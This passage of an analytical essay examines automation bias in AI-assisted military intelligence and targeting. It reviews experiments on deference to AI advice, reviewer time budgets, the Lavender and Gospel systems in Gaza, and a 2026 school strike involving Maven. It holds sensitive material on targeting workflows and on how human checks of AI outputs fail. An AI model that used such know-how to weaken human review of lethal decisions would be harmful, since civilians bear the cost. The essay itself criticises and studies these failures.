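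These results may be consistent with the military ones. In the aircraft tests, everyone committed to an answer before receiving advice, and in the Australian scenes, people could see the target for themselves. But someone who puts a puzzle straight to a chatbot has no answer of their own to compare with its reply, which is written in fluent prose.

If that explains the difference, an intelligence unit should worry more about an analyst who asks a language model what 200 reports say about the missile battery than about one who looks at a picture with a box on it. The analyst using the language model hasn't read the reports and has no opinion yet. Asking analysts how sure they feel will not reveal the problem, since the Bundeswehr soldiers were about as confident with AI as without it.

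Omissions remain the largest gap in this evidence. However sceptical the illustration unit's analysts are of the detector's alerts, they depend completely on it not to miss anything in the tiles they never open. Changing their attitude is no substitute for opening some of those tiles.

### How to judge a remedy

A remedy for automation bias can appear to work because it makes people reject more of the tool's outputs, including the correct ones. In the illustration unit, analysts accept 95 per cent of the detector's true alerts and 20 per cent of its false ones. Suppose the unit tries either a stern warning about AI errors or a lesson on which kinds of alert tend to be false. The results below are invented.

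| | True alerts accepted, of 108 | False alerts accepted, of 294 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 103 | 59 |
| After the warning | 92 | 29 |
| After the lesson | 103 | 29 |

Both remedies halve the number of false alerts that reach the map. But the warning also makes the analysts dismiss correct alerts for 11 more vehicles, so it makes them more cautious without making them better at telling good alerts from bad. A manager who tested the analysts by planting only false alerts would miss this and think the two remedies equally good.

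General training in AI is the remedy that governments mention most, and the evidence for it is indirect. The cadets did well, but for reasons nobody has established. The nine-country results even suggest that a short introduction could increase deference, by turning people who know nothing about AI into people who know a little. (Neither study tested a course by comparing people before and after it.)

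There is better evidence for letting people practice with a tool's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained students to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail, though even they didn't check everything they should have. For the illustration unit, an hour spent reviewing netted vehicles the detector missed and tractors it wrongly flagged would probably help more than a lecture on neural networks.

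Analysts need to repeat such practice, because they gradually become less cautious when a tool works well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After a detector improves, analysts are therefore more likely to miss each remaining error. The total number of missed errors may still fall, but by less than the detector's improvement would suggest.

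Displaying an AI's confidence score can help people decide which outputs to doubt. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), using a task in which people predicted others' incomes with help from an AI. Participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their final decisions were no more accurate, partly because the cases that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for the people too. An analyst who doubts an alert because of its low score may still lack the knowledge needed to correct it.

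People also act on such signals whether or not the signals are accurate. The cadets deferred more to the "extensively tested" adviser although it was no more accurate than the other one. An overconfident score, like that of the experimental Air Force tool, would therefore lead analysts to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants. The scores are worth displaying only after a unit has checked them against results from its own terrain. When conditions change, the unit should hide them until it has checked them again.

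The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanatory features reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's advice. But an explanation that makes people readier to accept good advice may also make them readier to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The participants were judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions.

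An explanation is most useful when it gives the analyst something to check. "Long vehicle with four axles, consistent with a launcher" only restates the conclusion. A link to the original image, with its date and an earlier picture of the same place, lets the analyst see that the vehicle has stood there since spring with a flat tyre. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found that designs work best when they prompt people to verify an output independently, while explanations that are simplistic or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

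Having people answer before they see the tool's answer is the most promising of these remedies. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, describes an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. The experiment compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, by asking for an initial decision, making them wait for the AI's answer, or showing it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and the benefits were greatest for those who enjoy hard thinking.

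The aircraft experiments can't confirm this result, because every participant answered first, so there was no comparison group. They do show that answering first has limits, since the civilians still followed wrong advice in about 18 per cent of cases. Answering first may also increase aversion, because people dislike abandoning an answer they've already given. Nobody appears to have tested the method on working intelligence analysts.

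It is also harder to apply in the illustration unit than it sounds. The analysts open only tiles that the detector has flagged, so even with the box hidden they know there was an alert. To get an independent first answer, the unit would have to mix in tiles without alerts. Adding one for each of the 402 alerts, at a minute each, would add 6.7 hours to the 20 hours of review. It would also give the analysts a small chance of finding one of the 12 objects that the detector had missed.

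Forming a judgment before seeing the tool's answer takes less time with text. Before asking a language model where the missile battery has gone, the analyst could read three of the reports and write down a provisional answer with a probability, which takes perhaps ten minutes. If the model's answer differs, the analyst has a reason to open its sources. The method fails if the next question arrives before those ten minutes are up, so it depends on how much time and independence the unit gives its reviewers.

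## Giving human reviewers enough time, independence and practice

Reviewers who are short of time tend to approve whatever they are given. A review improves safety only if the reviewer can recognise an error and has the authority to stop it.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) repeats an extreme example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. An operator sits in a closed room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press authorises a weapon to fire. The operator approves every shot but knows only that the light is on, and so could never have a good reason to refuse.

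### How review time limits the number of targets

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day, and its software proposes 1,000 targets a day. The reviewers have 200 hours between them, or 12 minutes for each target. If the procedure requires three successive checks by different people, each check gets 4 minutes.

In the illustrations so far, a thorough check takes two hours, so the 20 reviewers could complete only 100. The table compares their options, assuming that 10 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong and that reviewers never reject a genuine one. The catch rates for the shorter checks are invented.

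| Time per target | Targets checked | Catch rate | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 1 hour | 200 | 70% | 6 | 3% |
| 2 hours | 100 | 80% | 2 | 2% |

The thorough check lets through 2 wrong targets instead of 50, mainly because the headquarters approves far fewer targets, and 810 genuine targets have to wait as a result. To keep the error rate at 2 per cent, the headquarters should still accept only 100 proposals a day, choose them by importance and urgency, and leave the other 900 unapproved. A commander who wants 300 targets a day then needs 60 reviewers, or evidence from planted errors that a shorter check works equally well.

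Software can also increase the number of checks without hurrying anyone's judgement. If reviewers spend 80 of the 120 minutes finding the latest image, the map and the old reports, a tool that collects them would cut the check to 40 minutes, and the same 20 people could check 300 targets. But they would see only the evidence the tool had found. If it failed to retrieve a recent image, every reviewer would miss that image.

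### Three reviewers and one record

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But if all three read the same outdated record, they may miss exactly the same errors. Together they would then miss 10 per cent, as many as one reviewer working alone.

Most real reviews fall between these extremes. In the next table, each reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 errors. Some of those 100 are impossible to see in the shared record, and each reviewer independently misses the rest through lapses of attention.

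| Errors that nobody could see in the record | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 27 | 21 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If only 20 of the 1,000 errors cannot be detected from the record, three reviewers miss about 20 times as many errors as the simple multiplication predicts. A fourth reviewer would hardly help, but a new image of each site might reveal most of the 20.

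Several arrangements make checks more independent:

- Other sources. The second reviewer works from evidence that the first did not use, such as a new image or the original intercept.
- Other people. The reviewer did not propose the target, does not work for the person who did, and records a verdict before seeing anyone else's.
- A duty to argue the opposite. One reviewer has to make the best case that the target is civilian, say what evidence would prove it, and look for that evidence.

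The duty to argue the opposite can become a ritual, because colleagues soon learn to ignore someone whose job is to object to everything. The duty works better if an objection has a consequence, for example if nobody can approve the target until someone has answered it in writing with evidence.

Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, describes the diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with co-workers or an automated system. If one careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors, three independent reviewers who each relaxed and missed 30 per cent would together miss only 2.7 per cent. But if each missed more than about 46 per cent, the three would do worse than the one careful reviewer. Dividing 12 minutes into three checks therefore makes sense only if 4 minutes is enough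 to read a separate source properly.

### Measuring a reviewer's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a way to measure how much of a decision comes from the person and how much from the tool. They compare how unpredictable the person's decision is before and after an observer learns what the tool recommended. In their notation, X is the person's decision, Y is the tool's output and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The person's share is

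H(X | Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the person always does what the tool recommends, because the observer who knows Y then has no uncertainty left about the decision. It is 100 per cent if the tool's output gives no clue to the decision.

For example, suppose a tool recommends "approve" for half of all cases and "reject" for the rest, and a reviewer follows it 90 per cent of the time, whichever it recommends. Before seeing the recommendation, the observer is as uncertain about the reviewer's decision as about a coin toss, which is 1 bit of entropy. Seeing the recommendation reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the reviewer's share is 47 per cent. If the reviewer departed from the tool in fewer than 2 cases in 100, the share would be about 12 per cent.

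Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students saw rectangles of different heights and had to decide whether each came from a batch of shorter, intact items or taller, defective ones. The two batches overlapped in height, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed a classification system's result for each item.

The most instructive case paired people with a tool much more accurate than they were. For half of the students, the rectangles' heights overlapped so much that they could have sorted only about 69 per cent of the items correctly by eye, while the better system was right about 87 per cent of the time. To get the best results, these students should have contributed a share of 12 per cent, overruling the light only when a rectangle was extremely tall or short. Their actual share averaged 46 per cent. Their sensitivity with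 the tool's help was 2.0, lower than the tool's own 2.3, so they would have done better if they had always followed the light. In a second experiment, with 30 students, the share was nearly the same, at 43 per cent.

The students nevertheless judged their own contribution "quite accurately". They used a seven-point scale to rate statements about, for example, whether they had relied more on the system than on themselves. Their average ratings rose and fell with their measured shares. The ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. They judged the responsibility of another person in the same position much as they judged their own.

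An officer who complains of being a rubber stamp may therefore be right, and the unit should investigate. However, the evidence comes from students who learned after every rectangle whether they had been correct. Target reviewers may wait weeks for such feedback or never get it, so they may judge their share less accurately. The experiments also did not examine how time pressure affects this judgment.

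A high share does not show that a review is good, since someone who approved targets by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent. The weak students' mistake was to overrule a better judge using much the same kind of information. A reviewer who opens a recent image that the tool never had may overrule the tool just as often and be right. A unit should therefore use the measure together with the catch rate. A share near zero means the reviewers are adding almost nothing, while a high share with a low catch rate means they are mostly adding their own errors.

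### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The fiercest dispute about human review concerns two systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being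 a stamp of approval". He spent 20 seconds on each supposed junior militant, only to check that the person was a man.

Such a voice check can show that the software has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has marked a man who was given a militant's old phone, which is one of the errors the officers described. Listening for longer would not catch any errors of that kind.

The 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could have been between about 7 and 14 per cent. According to B., the army lowered the rating threshold for attacks on days when it ran short of targets, and the software at times marked civil defence workers and police officers. The test result did not apply to lists made at the lower threshold, because they included people whom the software rated as less likely to be militants. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.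 Even at a 10 per cent error rate, 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The IDF rejected this account in a statement that The Washington Times (2024) reported on 3 April. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. Parts of both accounts could be true, because the statement sets out what the directives require, while +972's sources describe what they say they did.

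*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people. According to the text that the NZ Herald republished, vetting a target from either system took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-source intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the war began. Some soldiers attacked without any corroboration, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male. The IDF replied that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced collateral damage, and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

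Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation to argue that early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The investigation partly supports this, because it describes long reviews as well as short ones and shows that the army chose its own rules of evidence. But it also repeats the claim about checking only that a target was male. Most likely, some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target during some weeks, and this was not the practice everywhere. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

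If Kahn and colleagues are right, even a careful analyst could have approved many wrong targets, because the rule accepted a single source. One of +972's sources defended the rule, arguing that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and has to live with the errors.

The published figures cast some doubt on that defence, at least for buildings. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, and that the system then produced 100 a day. At two hours per target, 20 people working ten-hour days could have checked those 100. By 2 November 2023, the army said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day, which would have taken about 90 people to check. The targeting centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. They had other duties, and Lavender's names also needed checking,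 so checking everything thoroughly may have been impossible. But the army could have attacked fewer targets a day. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* observes that generating targets rapidly creates a need to authorise them rapidly.

Senior commanders' intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, according to former officials in the NZ Herald text. One former official doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew. Commanders therefore could not single out algorithmic findings for an extra check, or notice when two findings came from the same algorithm.

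### When reviewers lose the skill

A reviewer with enough time and a separate source still needs the skill to interpret that source. Three people told the Post that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, had cut its Arabic specialists as it hired more engineers. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language software misunderstood important slang. Hamas operatives often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software could not tell the two meanings apart. A reviewer has to know Arabic well to catch that error, so cutting the specialists makes the software harder to check.

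Two former senior commanders went further and partly blamed the focus on AI for the failure to foresee the October attack. Low-ranking analysts had once been able to take a warning straight to senior commanders. Before the attack, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaching the border could not get a meeting with them in time. These are critics' views, and the unit's commander declined to comment. Many things besides software can stop a warning from reaching senior commanders.

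Individual analysts can lose skills too, even if they keep their jobs. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of NATO's two supreme commanders, warned that people who use AI need to remain able to criticise what it shows them. The article found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how its AI tools affect their users.

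A closer measurement comes from a medical task that resembles image analysis. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied Polish doctors who search live video of the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Their clinics had introduced software that marks suspicious spots. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without the software, some before the clinics introduced it and some after. Doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22 per cent of the later ones.

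The doctors appear to have become worse at searching unaided within months. The study didn't randomly assign anyone to use the software, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the decline. It also measured how well doctors search alone, which is only part of checking a tool. For the illustration unit's detector, searching alone is the most important part, because an analyst who opens an unflagged tile has to find any missed vehicle without a box marking it.

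Research on pilots suggests that thinking skills fade sooner than practised routines. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. By analogy, an all-source analyst who lets a language model compare reports may still read each one well but become slower to notice when two conflict.

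### The cost of practice in hours

If each of the twelve analysts in the illustration unit spends one hour of every shift viewing tiles with the detector switched off, this takes 12 hours a day, or 15 per cent of the 80 viewing hours that the detector saves. At one minute a tile, they view 720 tiles a day this way.

Some of these can be tiles that the detector did not flag, so that the practice also helps to find objects it missed. But an analyst who viewed only those would come across an object about once in eight hours, too rarely to learn much. The supervisor should mix in old tiles that contain known objects, including vehicles under nets, and show the analysts the answers afterwards. If an analyst's unaided hit rate falls from month to month, an hour is not enough, and the unit needs to schedule more practice or let the detector filter fewer tiles.

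All-source analysts need longer exercises. In the Bundeswehr University experiment, experienced analysts took nearly four hours to work through 50 texts without AI. A weekly exercise of that length would take about 8 per cent of a 50-hour week. It could use a real question, so that the hours also contribute to the unit's work.

If each of the 20 target reviewers spent an hour a day on practice, the time available for reviews would fall from 200 hours to 180, and the number of thorough checks from 100 to 90. A headquarters that doesn't lower its daily limit by ten targets will either cut the practice or shorten the reviews.

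## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Late in the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The US military had recorded the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. Analysts maintained that record, Maven helped turn it into a proposed target, and several people in turn reviewed the proposal before the launch.

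The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously to CNN or Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account on 21 September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's main sources took part in the inquiry but said there were limits on what they could share. Officials may also prefer an account that blames another office or a supplier.

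### The death toll

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's figure as 156, including 120 children. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Republican congressman Thomas Massie has also used the total of 156. According to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, he listed the victims other than the children and teachers as seven parents trying to get their children out,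 a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child.

The higher figures come from the Iranian government. In March its officials reported at least 175 dead, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). State media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen. A UN communication that month put the total at 168 or more, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The lower figures seem more reliable because one of them has a breakdown that adds up and the UN mission arrived at nearly the same number.

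### An old label and a lost note

The school building once belonged to the Guard base next door. It was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago, according to an Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in July. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, Straight Arrow News reports. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

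The official record did not change. American planners draw their targets from MIDB, a database from the 1980s that relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing faults by 2020. Some target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, had prioritized Iran's missiles, China and North Korea over Iran's navy, The New York Times (2026) reported in March.

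In 2019, one analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the target database. According to press reports cited in a senators' letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), colleagues looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. The military therefore had a warning almost seven years before the strike, but nobody seems to have been responsible for acting on it. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

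The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody examined the pictures closely, or the people who did were looking for signs of a naval base and found nothing to contradict the label. A reviewer who compared them with a picture from 2013 would have been more likely to notice the new wall through the base's grounds and ask why it was there.

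### The warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's systems had contained warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date and needed another check. Three sources said senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" and said the decision contributed directly to the school strike. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

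Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of the CNN report. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first and didn't get to all the fixed ones. That order makes sense for avoiding wasted missiles, because a launcher may have driven away while a building is still where it was. But a building's use can change, so for protecting civilians, an old record of a fixed site near homes and shops may be more dangerous than an old record of a launcher in the desert.

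The number of records that carried a warning isn't public. If hundreds did, the warning on the Minab record did little to distinguish the school from a barracks with no recent photographs, and a commander who held off on every target with a warning might have had few fixed targets left. A more useful warning would have combined the age of the record with signs of civilian use nearby. Still, commanders who bypass a warning because it is too common accept a risk of unknown size, and checking 50 of the flagged records would have given them a rough estimate of how many were wrong.

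### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That was an average of about 460 a day. Israel had attacked another 3,400 targets. Klare reports that after a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so the lists could keep up with the strikes.

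The accounts differ on how much time planners had before the war. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, says the collapse of negotiations left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. In their letter, the senators object that the administration had spent weeks planning. Both can be true if planning began weeks before the war but the final target list was ready only days before it.

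If a thorough check takes two hours, the figure used for the illustration unit, then checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or five days for 40 people working ten hours a day. Comparing each label with a recent image, and doing nothing more, might take ten minutes a target, so 17 people could check the whole list in one ten-hour day. These times are invented, and real checks may need imagery that takes longer to obtain, but they suggest that even a few days would have been enough for a basic check of every fixed site.

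Planners could also have struck the sites they had verified and left the rest for later. The argument against waiting is that the opening attack was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a naval headquarters spared on the first day would probably have been empty on the second. This is a serious reason to attack the base promptly, but a much weaker reason to attack each building in the compound without checking what it was.

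### What Maven did

Bloomberg's sources say Maven was used between the original intelligence work and the later reviews. The Minab site was entered with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists and assessing how each target served the operation's aims, but Maven did much of that work in minutes.

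The same officials said that some personnel at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has explained why they expected this, but it is understandable. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and a user may well assume that it compares them.

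A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. Palantir may therefore be describing its duties correctly, but the data may still have gone unchecked if the staff thought the tool was checking it and Palantir thought the staff were.

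This account is slightly at odds with CNN's. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who saw no warning from Maven and took that as reassurance, an error of omission of the kind automation bias produces. CNN's sources describe commanders who knew of warnings and overrode them, a decision to accept risk that has little to do with trust in a machine. The two groups may have been different people, and the warnings may have reached senior officers without appearing on the screens of those who reviewed individual targets. A better warning would help the staff in Bloomberg's account, but not a commander who is determined to proceed.

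Reports also differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows whether a language model processed the Minab record.

### Many reviewers, one classification

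After Maven, the target went through several human reviews. The usual sequence involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and ends with the crew that launches the missile. According to The New Indian Express, the officials said they remained highly confident throughout that the site was military. Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій* relays, in Ukrainian, that one of them told Bloomberg they had been sure of their intelligence and had learned from Minab never to be too sure.

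The confidence probably came from the number of reviews as well as the record. A lawyer has some reason to think a target is sound if analysts and imagery specialists have already approved it. But if they all relied on the same classification, the later approvals added almost no new evidence.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Semafor technology editor Reed Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to former military officials, the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from lists that the US has compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which can detect small changes. The officials didn't know whether anyone had asked for one. Because the comparison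 depends on a person's suspicion under this procedure, it would seldom be used on the sites that look most ordinary.

Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether it also requested vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official cited by The Decoder thought it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If vetting did take place, it failed, and it is unclear what evidence the vetters used.

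### The civilian-harm team

One group responsible for looking for civilians, the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, never saw the target. The Pentagon had built up this staff after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten misidentified civilians in August 2021. About 200 people once worked on civilian harm across the department, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people according to Bloomberg's sources. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

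No member of the team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so restoring the ten posts alone might have changed nothing. If each review took half an hour, ten people working 50 hours a week could have covered 1,000 targets in one week, while one person would have needed ten weeks.

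The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. There is some reason to think it would have, because the team's work included mapping a target's civilian surroundings, such as schools and clinics. The other reviewers started from a record that described a base. Someone who started from a map of the town's schools would have been using a different source and looking for schools. But the team could also have missed the school if it had looked only outside the compound wall.

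### Did too much automation cause the strike, or too little?

Bloomberg's sources list overreliance on AI among the causes, along with bad data, haste and the staff cuts. By this account, Maven let a few people assemble a very large list of targets without the hours that staff used to spend on each one. Those hours were not intended as a check on old records, but someone who spends an afternoon on a target's file has more chances to notice outdated information than someone who receives a ranked list in minutes.

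Albergotti's sources drew nearly the opposite conclusion in March. They blamed the people who build target lists for overlooking changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Software can search such listings for every target on a list, and Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. He also points out that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while sites like this one came from older lists.

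The factual part of this argument is strong, since the wrong label and the missing link between the databases both predated Maven. It is less certain that AI would have avoided the mistake, because several current models misidentified the same school in the Vals tests. Searching for "school" near each set of coordinates is simpler and more reliable than using a model to interpret pictures. The article also appeared six months before Bloomberg's sources described the inquiry's findings on staff and their reliance on Maven, so its headline claims more than anyone could have known at the time.

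Distinguishing between kinds of automation resolves some of the disagreement. Maven automated the production of the target list, but it seems nobody had automated the search for reasons to remove a site from it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian buildings, and a checking tool flags nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990.

| | No checking tool | With the tool |
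|---|---|---|
| Targets that get a two-hour check | 1,000 | 59 |
| Hours of review | 2,000 | 118 |
| Civilian sites that receive a check | 10 | 9 |

Twelve analysts could review the flagged targets in a day. The tool would leave one civilian site unexamined, so it can't replace a person's check of every target. But it sends reviewers first to the targets where they are most likely to find a mistake. It would have been a great improvement for a headquarters that was going to skip the thorough checks anyway.

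Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, has made remarks that fit both readings. He told Semafor that there is a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting human review short. In the account The Decoder cites, he also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A tool that speeds up targeting when there are too few experts will produce more targets per expert, even if no one trusts it too much.

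### Changes at Centcom and in Maven

Since the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Centcom has added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. In October it held a symposium on civilian harm with outside experts and allies. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by 18 November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its marketing.

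These changes address the right weakness, because they make the software look for evidence against a target. The only public evidence that they work comes from one person familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That doesn't show what share of wrong records the checks catch, or how many sound targets they also flag. If false alarms are very common, commanders in a hurry may bypass these warnings as well.

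Maven still cannot correct the official database. Unless an analyst corrects the database by hand, a discrepancy that Maven finds will stay in Maven, much as the 2019 note stayed in its own tool, and other headquarters that use the database will get the old label. The new features also give staff more reason to expect the system to catch stale data, so they may check less carefully themselves.

Centcom could measure all this by planting errors in a rehearsal list. It could add the old records of 50 former military sites that are now schools, clinics or homes, then count how many the software flags and how many the reviewers then remove. If it has run such a test, it hasn't published the result. A series of further incidents with civilian casualties followed the Minab strike, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but they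 can't be used to judge the reforms without details of each one.

### The inquiries

Within a week, the first two stages of the U.S. military's standard damage assessment pointed to an American strike, Cohen reports. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Centcom submitted findings in April, and Centcom has held them since.

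In the third stage of the damage assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. That stage had not begun by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a notable strike. They linked this to events of the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. A US official said instead that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay since April was due to the need to trace failures going back years.

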